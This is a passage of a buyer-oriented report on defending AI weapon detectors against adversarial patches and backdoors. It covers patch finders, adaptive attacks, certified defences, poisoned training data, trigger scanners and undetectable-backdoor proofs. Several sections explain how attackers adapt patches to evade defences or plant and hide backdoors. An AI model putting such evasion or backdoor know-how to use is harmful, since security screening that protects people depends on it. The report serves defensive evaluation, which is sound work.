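Other defences leave the detector unchanged and clean up the image first. Software searches for a region that looks like an adversarial patch, blacks it out or smooths it, and passes the edited image to the detector. Some patch finders look for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, some look for unusually dense detail, and others are neural networks trained on examples of patches. All of them depend on the patch covering a limited region and on the threat remaining recognisable after that region is blacked out or smoothed.

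Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences, most of them patch finders, on eleven detectors. They built a collection of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. Without a defence, the average precision for detecting people was 31%. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised it to about 76%, while the weakest patch finders reached 56% to 61%. Scores for some combinations of detector and attack were well below these averages, as low as 56% for NutNet and 41% for PAD.

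Some of these methods are too slow for live video. PAD took about 30 seconds per image and NutNet about 0.07 seconds. The invented school with 100 cameras analyses 100 frames a second, so it would need about 3,000 processors like those in the test to run PAD, but eight to run NutNet.

A patch finder can also mask the object the detector needs to see. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels. On these photos, PAD did worse than several methods it had beaten in the digital tests, because it tended to mistake people for patches. The same error could hide a gun from the detector. The risk may be greater in a baggage scan, since a weapon is itself a dense region with sharp edges. The vendor should therefore report how often the software masks part of a real threat when there is no attack.

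A detector can still miss a person after the defence has found the patch. In the comparison, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but the fewest attacks succeeded against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches. A vendor's claim to find 95% of patches is therefore of little use unless the vendor also gives the detection rate for weapons after the patches are masked.

Patch finders often fail on patterns they have not seen. With SAC, a network trained to outline patches, as its defence, a detector had an average precision of only 4% against one clothing pattern. This rose to 71% after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, which did not include that pattern. The same retraining raised the score with another patch finder only from 18% to 22%, so more varied training data can help a great deal, but not always.

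Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured the same weakness in software that only detects whether an image contains a patch. They trained each version on clean images and one of ten patches. The best version was right about 99% of the time on new images with the same patch. On the other nine patches, the best results were 80% on one collection of photographs and 77% on another, and adding image noise lowered accuracy by a further five or six percentage points. Training on one patch is a harsh condition that a vendor can easily improve on. Still, 99% is the kind of figure a vendor would put in a brochure, and Kumar and Agarwal warn that it can give "a false sense of security".

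An accuracy figure also doesn't show how many false alarms there are. If a patch finder wrongly flagged 1% of harmless frames, the hypothetical school would have 36,000 flagged frames a day. The school could not review them all by hand, and masking the flagged areas automatically would remove parts of harmless scenes and perhaps of real threats.

Ordinary noise, such as the grain in a dark camera image, can make an attack look much stronger. Kumar and Agarwal tested five detectors with patches that other researchers had computed for image classifiers. The patches alone lowered mAP by three to four points, while patches and noise together lowered it by 16 to 21 points. YOLO-v8's mAP fell from 36.7% to 33.4% with patches and to 15.9% with both. Kumar and Agarwal did not test noise alone, so it may have caused most of the loss.

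Their tests on classifiers give better evidence that noise helps the patch itself. Adding noise raised the attack's success rate against one network, ResNet-18, from 46% to about 78%. This rate apparently counts only images given the attacker's chosen label, since the network was wrong far more often than 46% of the time even without noise. Random noise would not normally push so many images towards one particular label. A buyer with cameras in dark places should ask for results with patches, with noise and with both.

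### Adaptive attacks

Most of the patches in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues were computed to fool the detector, not the patch finder in front of it. An attacker who knows about the patch finder can include it in the calculation and look for a pattern *p* that

minimises *S*(*p*) + *λD*(*p*)

*S* is the detector's average highest score for the object, as in the earlier patch attacks. *D* measures how strongly the defence reacts to the pattern, and *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying unnoticed. LGS, one of the oldest patch finders, looks for abrupt changes between pixels. An adaptive attacker therefore adds a penalty for such changes, which produces a smooth patch. *AdROD* (2026), a study of defences for self-driving cars, reports that smooth patches weakened both LGS and Jedi, which looks for dense detail.

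The next table combines two studies of Faster R-CNN. In the first column of results, the attack was not adapted to the defence. In the other two, Li and colleagues adapted the attack to each defence. The studies used different images and patches, so only large differences between the columns are informative.

| Defence | Patch that ignores the defence (Zheng and colleagues) | Adaptive patch (Li and colleagues) | Adaptive clothing pattern (Li and colleagues) |
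|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 37% | 0.2% |
| LGS | 81% | 24% | 4% |
| NAPGuard | 86% | 47% | 2% |
| Jedi | 68% | 64% | 2% |
| SAC | 66% | 57% | 0.3% |
| PBCAT | Not tested | 78% | 60% |

LGS and NAPGuard scored very well in the first column, but under an adaptive attack LGS did worse than no defence. None of the patch finders worked against the clothing pattern, because masking it leaves little of the person visible. PBCAT also did better in an easier test, keeping an average precision of 91% against T-SEA patches computed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN.

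A good result against an adaptive attack depends on how hard the attacker tried. SAC held up fairly well in the table, but Zheng and colleagues found it easy to bypass. *SpaNN* (2025) presents another patch finder and describes an adaptive attack. The attack weakened Jedi and a similar method far more than their developers had reported, although it was not designed for either.

In the SpaNN tests, the patches that were hardest to notice were also less effective at hiding people. A patch finder can therefore be worth having even if an expert can get around it, provided the buyer knows how much it helps in that case.

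Some defences seem strong only because they disrupt the attacker's calculation. If a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, the standard attack stalls, although patterns that fool the system may still exist. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) lists this problem, called gradient masking, among the most common reasons for incorrect claims of robustness. PAD's good result against adaptive attacks deserves some suspicion because Zheng and colleagues attribute it partly to the difficulty of calculating gradients through the large model PAD uses, and a different attack might not need those gradients. A vendor that reports an adaptive test should say how the testers dealt with steps that have no useful gradient.

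Adaptive attacks used to require a specialist for each defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an AI agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 defences tested in the original code from research projects. Those figures date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. A vendor can't assume that nobody will take the trouble to study its defence, but it can use the same kind of agent to test that defence.

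### Certified defences

A certified defence removes the need to guess how clever the attacker is. Its developers prove that no attack within a stated limit can succeed on certain images, whatever pattern the attacker uses. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, published the first such method for hiding attacks on object detectors. It works in four steps:

1. A conventional detector draws its boxes as usual.
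2. A second network judges many small parts of the image separately. Each judgement depends on only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only the judgements near it. In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels can reach at most 8 by 8 of the network's 48 by 48 positions.
3. The system adds up the evidence for objects in overlapping windows and marks the places where there is enough. It sets negative evidence to zero. A patch can therefore wipe out the evidence it covers, but can't cancel evidence elsewhere.
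4. The system compares the marks with the boxes. If a cluster of marks has no box, it raises an alert. If a box has no marks, the system trusts the box.

To certify an object in a test image, the tester removes all the evidence that a patch of a given size in one position could affect, checks whether enough marks remain on the object, and repeats this for every possible position. If the object passes each time, then wherever an attacker places a patch of that size, either the detector draws a box that covers at least part of the object or the system raises an alert. The method does not guarantee a complete box or the right class.

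An airport could accept an alert in place of a detection, since staff can open the bag. At a school, a reviewer would learn only that something in the picture had no matching detection. With YOLOv4 as the conventional detector, DetectorGuard also raised false alerts on 4% of ordinary images from VOC, a public collection of photographs. At the invented airport with 10,000 bags a day, this rate would add 400 alerts to the 500 false alarms. Processing took hardly any longer with a second graphics card and about twice as long without one.

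The guarantee covered few objects. Xiang and Mittal could certify 25% of the objects in VOC if the patch was far from the object, but only 8% if it could be on the object. In COCO, a harder collection, the figures were 10% and 2%. Larger objects were certified more often, which is a disadvantage for gun detection because a handgun fills only a few pixels of a typical camera image.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) replaces the alert with an actual detection. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector with one side covered and then with the other, which makes 120 partly covered images besides the original. For any single patch that is not too large, some of these images hide the whole patch but still show part of the object. The software merges the boxes from all the runs and removes duplicates in a way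 that an attacker can't exploit.

The table compares the two methods on VOC with the same conventional detector. A single square patch covered 1% of the image, and the confidence threshold was set so that the system found 80% of objects when there was no attack.

| Objects with a guarantee | Patch far away | Patch nearby | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard: box or alert | 31% | 23% | 10% |
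| ObjectSeeker: box of any class | 71% | 58% | 27% |
| ObjectSeeker: box of the correct class | 68% | 55% | 23% |

These figures are lower limits, and the detector may find many of the other objects under a real attack. They also depend on counting a box as a success even if it covers only a tiny part of the object. They apply to labelled test images, because the proof requires the object's location. For a real bag, the system can't determine whether the contents belong to the protected 27%.

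ObjectSeeker lowered average precision on ordinary images by about one point, but it must run the detector 121 times per image. Xiang and colleagues estimated that it could process 25 images a second with eight graphics cards and further optimisation. At that rate, the invented school would need 32 cards for its 100 frames a second. Covering a second patch would require applying every pair of the 120 masks, which would produce more than 7,000 images for each frame.

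A certificate for one patch would not cover several separate objects in a bag, like those in the X-Adv attack. A certificate limited to 1% of the image would not cover whole-body clothing patterns, which are larger than that. The proof could in principle still hold for a single small object in a bag, because it covers any change to the pixels the object occupies. But it would fail if the scanner readjusted the brightness of the whole image in response to the object.

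The ObjectSeeker results appear to be the most recent published certified rates for detectors that draw boxes. Later work has mostly dealt with classifiers. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee of a warning to images that earlier methods could not certify, including some that the classifier gets wrong. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the number of masks needed, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certified classifiers that list every class of object in an image without drawing boxes. This approach might suit a baggage lane, where the alarm depends on whether the bag contains a knife and a screener can then locate it, but the team tested it only on everyday photographs.

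An uncertified defence can easily look better than a certified one in a demonstration. When Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with one patch, the detector kept an average precision of 69% with ObjectSeeker, which is certified, and 87% with NutNet, which isn't. But the attack wasn't designed to get around either defence, and only ObjectSeeker has a guaranteed minimum that a better attack can't lower. A vendor who claims certification should state the largest patch and the number of patches the guarantee covers, where the patches may be, and the certified share for each class of weapon.

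### Other layers of protection

**Several views or sensors.** A second sensor helps most if it relies on different physics. A printed pattern that fools a camera does not affect a metal detector, but two cameras that feed the same model share its weaknesses. Suppose each of two sensors misses 20% of threats under attack. Together they miss 4% if their errors are independent, but up to 20% if the same threats fool both. Buyers should ask what share of attacked threats got past the complete system in tests.

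**Checks across video frames.** Software can compare a detection with earlier frames and flag a possible attack if a person is repeatedly detected and then lost. *AdROD* tested two versions of one defence and found that using changes over time located patches more precisely than using the detector's uncertainty. Such checks can delay an alert, and they don't apply to a baggage scanner that takes a single image. The vendor should report how often the whole system raised an alert in attacked videos, and how long it took.

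**Random inspection.** Staff can search a random sample of the bags that the software has cleared. If they search 5% of those bags and find 90% of the weapons in the bags they open, they will catch 4.5% of the weapons that the software misses. Someone who made ten attempts would have a 37% chance of being caught at least once. No attack on the model can reduce these odds, because the choice of bags does not depend on the image. The invented airport would have to search about 475 extra bags a day. Under alarm-only viewing, it could save time by having screeners view a random sample of the cleared images instead, but the screeners would miss some of the weapons too.

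Human review can catch some patch attacks because strong patches are usually conspicuous. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* that most attempts to disguise patches have made them less effective. Similarly, in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, undefended detectors kept an average precision above 70% against two methods that produce natural-looking patches, compared with 34% to 44% against three conventional methods. But human review helps only where people also see the images that raised no alarm, and even then an added object in an X-ray image may look like ordinary clutter.

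**Secrecy about the model.** If a vendor keeps its model secret, an attacker has to build a pattern on another model. This takes time, and the pattern often fails against the vendor's model, as it did in the road tests of commercial cars. A vendor therefore has good reason not to publish its weights.

Secrecy is nevertheless hard to rely on, because attacks can transfer between models and nobody can say in advance which ones will. Li and colleagues computed attacks on one PBCAT-trained detector and tried them against another. In some pairings the target scored more than 20 points higher than under an attack on its own weights, but in one the difference was less than four points. An attacker may not need a substitute model either. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes attacks that use only the detector's scores. Hiding the scores and limiting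 repeated trials make these attacks harder. If the weights leak, however, the vendor can't replace a model as quickly as a password. Secrecy should therefore supplement a defence that the vendor has tested against attacks that use the model's weights.

### Questions for each claim

The evidence in the last column should come from the product version and alarm threshold that the site will use.

| Vendor's claim | What it guarantees | Common overstatement | Evidence to request |
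|---|---|---|---|
| "We use adversarial training" | No fixed minimum; usually better results against attacks similar to those in training | The detector resists adversarial attacks in general | Attacks used in training; detection rate per weapon class against a different kind of attack; ordinary detection and false alarm rates before and after |
| "We find and remove patches" | No fixed minimum; helps if the software finds the pattern and enough of the threat remains | A high rate of patches found means a high rate of weapons found | Weapon detection rate after masking, with unfamiliar patterns and with noise; how often the software masks real threats; time per image |
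| "Our defence is certified" | For a stated share of test objects, no patch within the limits can hide the object; some methods promise only an alert | The whole product is provably secure | Size, number and position of patches covered; certified share per weapon class; meaning of "detected"; false alerts and speed |
| "We tested it against published attacks" | The product resisted those particular patterns | It will resist new ones | An adaptive test by people who had the weights and knew the defence, with their methods and time spent |
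| "We combine several views or sensors" | An attack must get past the rule that combines them | The separate miss rates can simply be multiplied | Measured miss rate of the complete system under an attack on all views or sensors |
| "We check across video frames" | A brief gap in detection need not prevent an alert | A pattern must fool every frame to succeed | Alert rate and delay on attacked videos, with the site's frame rate and alert rule |
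| "A person reviews every alarm" | Someone can dismiss false alarms | The reviewer will also catch missed weapons | Which images people see when there is no alarm; how many attacked threats they find |
| "Nobody knows our model" | An attacker has to work without the weights for as long as they stay secret | Attacks are impossible without the weights | White-box results; results of transferred attacks; public models used in the product; who can see scores |

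## Defences against poisoned data and backdoored models

Anyone who checks a model for a backdoor has to look for a trigger without knowing what it is. How well this works depends on what they can examine. If they have the training data, they can look for tampered images. If they have the model's weights, they can calculate which small changes to an image make the model fail. If they have only the finished product, they can feed it images and watch the output. Researchers have tested methods for all three situations, but mostly on image classifiers. Far fewer results exist for object detectors, and none seems to concern baggage scans or guns.

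### Checks on the training data

The vendor is usually the only party that can check the training data. Its most basic tool is a provenance record, which lists where each image came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. The record can't prove that an image is harmless, but if the vendor discovers that a contractor tampered with labels, it can use the record to find everything that contractor touched, remove it and retrain the model.

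Access control limits who can change images, labels and training code. It works best if a second person has to approve each change. The vendor should be strictest with files that affect many training images at once. In the earlier example of merged threat images, inspecting the 200 original gun scans by hand would take a day or two, far less time than checking all 5,000 merged images.

In double labelling, two people label the same image without seeing each other's work. Suppose a dishonest worker labels 500 gun images and deletes the box around the gun in 100 of them. If a colleague relabels a random fifth of the 500, about 20 of the deletions will show up as disagreements. Honest mistakes at a rate of 2% would cause only about two. If the worker had tampered with just ten images, the check would find about two of them, and nobody could tell these from honest mistakes. Double labelling also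 misses poisoned images whose labels are correct.

Outlier tests look for images that the network treats differently from others with the same label. A well-known one, activation clustering, works as follows:

1. The vendor trains a model on all the data, including any poisoned images.
2. Software runs every image of one class through the model and records its activations, the values in the last layer before the output.
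3. The software condenses these values to a few numbers per image and sorts the images into two groups with similar numbers.
4. If one group is unusually small or clearly separate, a person looks at the images in it.
5. The vendor removes or relabels the poisoned images and trains a new model from scratch.

The test relies on the network recognising clean images by the object and poisoned ones by the trigger, so their activations can differ even though they share a label. A small group may also consist of clean images, such as revolvers among pistols or images from a second scanner model, so someone has to inspect the images. Attackers can also design poisoned images whose activations resemble those of clean ones.

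Activation clustering can miss the most dangerous kind of poisoning in an object detector. An attacker who wants the detector to miss guns deletes their bounding boxes from the training data. The poisoned guns then have no class label, so a test of the labelled guns leaves them out. A vendor could instead train a second detector on a small, carefully checked data set, run it on all the training images and review every high-confidence detection that has no matching label.

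*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of defences. It implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences for image classifiers and tested 11,492 combinations of attack and defence, with between 0.1% and 10% of the training images poisoned. Activation clustering and most other defences that filter out suspicious images did worse as the poisoned share grew, because they missed more poisoned images.

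In tests on four image data sets with 5% of the training data poisoned, most defences weakened the backdoor without much loss of ordinary accuracy. Most were noticeably less effective on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four, whose images are still only 64 by 64 pixels. An old attack called Blended, which spreads a faint trigger over the whole image, withstood most defences on all four data sets. A vendor's test against BadNets alone is very weak evidence that a defence works, because most defences removed that backdoor easily.

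### Reconstructing triggers from the weights

A backdoor gives the network a shortcut, since one small change is enough to turn almost any image into the attacker's chosen class. Neural Cleanse, an early and influential defence, looks for such shortcuts. For each class *t*, it searches for a pattern *p* and a mask *m* that

minimise the average of *L*(*f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*), *t*) + *λ*|*m*| over a set of clean images *x*

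The mask determines which pixels the pattern replaces, and |*m*| is its size. The first term favours a pattern that makes the model classify every image as *t*, and the second keeps the pattern small. Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

Searching every class to the end takes a long time. K-Arm works on one class at a time and keeps switching to the class that looks most promising, because its pattern is already small or is shrinking quickly. It makes some choices at random so that it also searches classes that progress slowly at first. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another older method, with slightly better accuracy.

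IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a research programme called TrojAI in 2020. Teams received models, some with a backdoor and some without, and wrote software to tell them apart. The US standards institute NIST then ran the software on models that the teams had not seen. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach. In the five image classification rounds with published results for this approach, the best team's area under the ROC curve (AUC) ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

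The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) points out that it requires no knowledge of the trigger. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small models and with a reference set of similar models known to be clean or backdoored, which a buyer of a commercial detector does not have.

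Object detectors are harder to scan because they predict many boxes per image, and a trigger could affect any of them. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per detector, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. One team developed ODSCAN, which first picks the most suspicious pairs of classes and then focuses on the boxes that respond most strongly. It takes a few hundred seconds. In the team's own evaluation on 594 detectors, about half of them backdoored, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classifiers. In the harder of two TrojAI rounds, its AUC was 0.93.

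These are the strongest results for object detectors, but the report describes ODSCAN as searching for triggers that change an object's class. The results may not cover triggers that make an object vanish, which matter most at a checkpoint. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's scanner also looks for these, and how often it finds them.

Clean models also cause false alarms in backdoor scans. They can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and small patches can fool many of them. The ODSCAN paper reports that such patches could succeed more than half the time on clean detectors, while triggers reconstructed from backdoored detectors often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time.

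False alarms matter more to a buyer than they do in a competition, where half the models are backdoored. Suppose a scanner flags 94% of backdoored products and 6% of clean ones, and one product in 1,000 has a backdoor. Only about one flag in 65 would be correct. A flag is a good reason to question the vendor, but it doesn't prove sabotage.

A scan can also miss a backdoor. Trigger reconstruction assumes a small, consistent trigger. Some TrojAI researchers designed a training method, GRASP, that makes the model respond less sharply around the trigger, and backdoors planted with it escaped methods that search by gradient. Many detection programs depended heavily on details such as the learning rate used in training. A vendor that reports a scan should say which types of trigger it covered and whether anyone had tested the scanner on the same kind of threat detector.

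### Pruning and retraining

A vendor can also try to weaken a possible backdoor without proving that there is one. Pruning removes neurons that hardly respond to clean images or that react abnormally to small disturbances. Fine-tuning trains the model further on images the vendor trusts, and many methods combine the two.

Pruning can damage a model that has no backdoor. In a TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, simple pruning still left the trigger working 24% of the time and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A method trained on other backdoored models to correct the network's activations left the trigger working 7% of the time, and clean models kept 98% accuracy. But that method requires first building a collection of similar backdoored models, and street-sign classifiers are much simpler than baggage detectors.

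Fine-tuning on a few clean images can leave a backdoor almost untouched, and more poisoning doesn't always make a backdoor harder to remove. In one example in *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on clean images equal to 5% of the training set. This removed much of the backdoor when 10% of the training images had been poisoned, but very little when only 5% had been. Before fine-tuning, the model with less poisoning already classified 99% of the clean images correctly, compared with 92% for the other, so fine-tuning had little left to correct and probably changed the weights less.

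Chan and colleagues' detectors, described earlier, also kept some of their backdoors after fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. A vendor who retrains downloaded weights on its own clean data may well reduce the risk, but should not claim to have eliminated it. The buyer also needs new detection and false alarm rates for the retrained model, since retraining may have made it worse at finding weapons.

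### Tests with queries only

Many vendors will not hand over their models' weights. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for developers who have only a single finished model and a few clean images, with no access to the model's internals. The tester chooses a general type of trigger, such as a patch or a faint pattern over the whole image. For each possible target class, the software starts with a random trigger of that type, changes it slightly, adds it to the clean images and checks whether the model moves closer to choosing that class.

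Counting wrong answers would give the search too little guidance, since a slightly better trigger often doesn't change any label. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoother score:

score = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−*λδ*(*x*))) over the clean images *x*

Here *δ*(*x*) is the model's confidence in the target class minus its highest confidence in any other class, after adding the trigger. The score rises gradually as the model's output shifts towards the target class, and *λ* sets how steeply. Early in the search, the software often accepts a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one. Later, it rarely accepts a worse one. If the final score is above about 95%, the tester treats the model as backdoored.

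In most tests, DeBackdoor worked better than methods with far more access. When a patch affected images of every class, DeBackdoor detected all the backdoored models and Neural Cleanse detected 75% to 100%. When the patch affected only one class, DeBackdoor detected 88% to 100% and Neural Cleanse at most 23%. Neither wrongly flagged more than 5% of clean models. The one-class results are more relevant to weapon detection, because an attacker who wants to hide guns only needs the patch to affect images of guns.

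However, all these models were image classifiers, and DeBackdoor finds only the types of trigger it searches for. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which can miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a description of it.

The test also requires sending digital images to the product and reading its confidence scores. A full search uses 10,000 steps with 32 images each, or 320,000 images per class. This takes about a minute on a graphics card. With real bags and ten seconds per scan, it would take 37 days of nonstop scanning, and staff would have to build a new physical trigger at every step. A buyer who wants this test should ask the vendor for a supervised test interface that returns scores. The vendor can switch the interface off afterwards.

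*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes BProm, another method that uses only queries. BProm adds a specially computed border to images from an unrelated task so that the suspect model can classify them without any change to its weights. Backdoored models adapt to the new task less well than clean ones. The tester learns to recognise the difference from about 20 small models trained for comparison, some of them deliberately backdoored. BProm separated clean and backdoored models perfectly for two classic attacks on a standard set of small images. It also needs confidence scores, and the evidence again comes from image classifiers.

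Huang and colleagues also tested programs that check each incoming image for a trigger. On backdoored models, two of these programs had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.93, but on clean models they did no better than guessing. A site that installs such a program on a clean detector may therefore get extra false alarms and no benefit.

### The mystery-shopping study

The methods above mostly look for a trigger pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors without one. The attacker adds a category of unrelated images to a class, for example by training a model to label fruit and vegetables as "horse". The model still recognises horses, and the added images share no small pattern.

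In the study's scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and orders a model from a company that trains models for others. The authority supplies clean training data and knows the full training recipe, including the network design. Even an honest provider would not return exactly the model that the authority could train itself, because parallel computing and rounding make each training run slightly different. The authority therefore needs to know how much clean models normally differ:

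1. It trains a reference pool of 14 clean models with different random starting points and 14 poisoned models with backdoors of its own.
2. It runs the same images through two models and compares their raw outputs for each image. The standard deviation of these differences is the distance between the models.
3. It measures the distance from the provider's model to every clean model in the pool and takes the median.
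4. It calls the model poisoned if the median is above a threshold, which it has chosen because it best separates the clean and poisoned models in the pool.

The researchers report Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models detected plus the share of clean models accepted, minus one. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect test gives 1. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, a J of 0.86 means the test classified 93% of them correctly.

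The table shows results for two image datasets with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The authority compared the models on either ordinary test images or images generated to expose a backdoor. The software that generated these searched for images that the provider's model confidently assigned to a class but that differed from normal examples of that class. For the poisoned "horse" model, it produced pictures that looked like fruit.

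| Models tested | J, ordinary test images | J, generated images | J, K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, adversarial training, some providers adapt | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

K-Arm probably failed because it looks for small triggers and these backdoors have none. The new method did better when the authority ordered a model with adversarial training. But the samples were small, so a perfect score on 28 models is statistically compatible with a true J as low as 0.80. Results also varied with the task. On face recognition, J was 0.50 with ordinary test images and 0.07 with generated ones.

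The last row includes providers who knew the detection method. They trained a clean model, then trained a backdoored one to copy its outputs on ordinary images. The two models were hard to distinguish on those images, and the generated images worked better for telling them apart. Using a larger pool of 180 models, which included examples of this adaptive attack, the authority correctly judged 43 of 50 test models. With pools of 28, the average J was 0.68. Hiding a backdoor more thoroughly made it harder to activate, but Berta and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find a better way to hide one.

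Few buyers of finished weapon detectors could use this method. Vendors train these products on private images with undisclosed methods, so buyers can't train the clean models needed for comparison. The researchers exclude services that rely on the provider's private data. Training the reference pool also costs about 100 times as much as training a single model, though the authority can reuse the thresholds as long as its test task stays secret. A provider that trained for fewer rounds than agreed could fail the test without having planted anything. A provider that suspects a test can also deliver a clean model, so a pass is weak evidence about the models it delivers to other customers.

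The method would suit a regulator or a group of airports that owns a large collection of scans and pays a company to train a detector on them. It would also suit a vendor that outsources its training. It would first need adapting to object detectors, because the study tested only image classifiers.

### What signed files and hashes prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file completely changes the hash, and constructing a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. To sign a model, the vendor processes its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

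Signing a model protects well against later tampering. If an intruder puts a backdoored model on the vendor's update server, a product that checks signatures will reject it unless the intruder has stolen the secret key. A hash without a signature is weaker, since an intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash. Buyers can use hashes to check that the model installed on site is the one they tested. The alarm threshold and the image processing need the same protection if they are stored in separate files.

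A signature does not prove that the file was clean when the vendor signed it. If an employee plants a backdoor during training, or the vendor unknowingly starts from poisoned weights, the backdoored model still gets a valid signature. An auditor can't easily prove that a model came from clean data by repeating the training, because, as Berta and colleagues explain, the same data and recipe usually produce slightly different weights and therefore a different hash. Signing can't replace checks on the data and training, which have to come first.

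### Limits on detection, and removal without detection

Better scanners will not solve the whole problem. In 2022, Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect unless the test also breaks standard cryptography. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, in one class of deep networks, backdoored and honestly trained models can be statistically almost identical. Even unlimited computing power and access to every weight would hardly help a tester look for signs of tampering in such a model.

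In their construction, the trainer hides a secret change *z* in the random numbers of the first layer. For any input *x*, the model *M* then gives nearly the same output with and without the change:

*M*(*x* + *z*) ≈ *M*(*x*)

The two inputs can look very different, and nobody without *z* can efficiently find another pair with such similar outputs. The proof applies only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the image and the later layers neither amplify nor shrink differences too much. Common detectors learn their first layer, so the result probably doesn't apply to them directly. The secret change is also made to pixel values, and someone with a real bag may be unable to reproduce it. Even so, no vendor can truthfully say that a scan of the weights rules out every backdoor.

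Attackers who can only poison labels have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that any training procedure that can teach a model to recognise a trigger can also teach a defender's model to recognise it. The defender needs the backdoored model's weights and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. Kaneko's experiments on four language models supported this. A buyer has no such examples before an attack, but the result may help investigators who have collected many afterwards.

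Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To calculate *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program calculate *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, and then the sum of the two results. All three calculations are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one specific *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

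This works because addition relates the answer for one input to the answers for others in a known way. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results where the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. Nobody knows such a function for deciding whether a bag contains a gun, so weapon detectors have no equivalent guarantee. Pruning and fine-tuning also aim to clean a model without first detecting a backdoor, but they lack such a proof.

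### What each level of access allows

Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering during use and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. Few buyers will get access to everything in the table, but an independent laboratory may be able to examine the data or weights under a confidentiality agreement.

| Access | What the buyer can verify | What remains uncertain | Evidence for object detectors |
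|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Where images came from; who labelled them; whether a second labeller agrees; whether a class contains an odd group of images | Poisoned images that blend in; backdoors that someone added directly to the weights | Very thin; *BackdoorBench* covers only image classifiers |
| Model weights | Whether a search finds a suspiciously effective trigger; whether the installed file is the tested one; how retraining changes performance | Triggers outside the search; backdoors designed to be undetectable; whether a flagged weakness is deliberate | ODSCAN and two TrojAI rounds; no known results for X-ray images or guns |
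| Queries with digital images and confidence scores | Whether the model responds to known types of trigger | New types of trigger; almost every backdoor if the product shows only alarms | None in the studies of DeBackdoor and BProm |
| Documents alone | Whether the vendor can name the sources of its data, labels and starting weights, and describes its checks in detail | Whether the documents are true; whether the model was clean when the vendor signed it | Not applicable, since documents don't test the model |

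## What vendors are asked to show, and how to ask

The public tests, laws and questionnaires for weapon detection software deal mainly with ordinary performance. European airports can look up which products have passed a laboratory evaluation, but the published results don't cover deliberate attacks. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning and adversarial examples, but as of December 2026 it doesn't yet require sellers of baggage or gun detection software to defend against them. Buyers who want evidence of these defences have to ask vendors for it and write the answers into the contract.

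### What an ECAC listing covers

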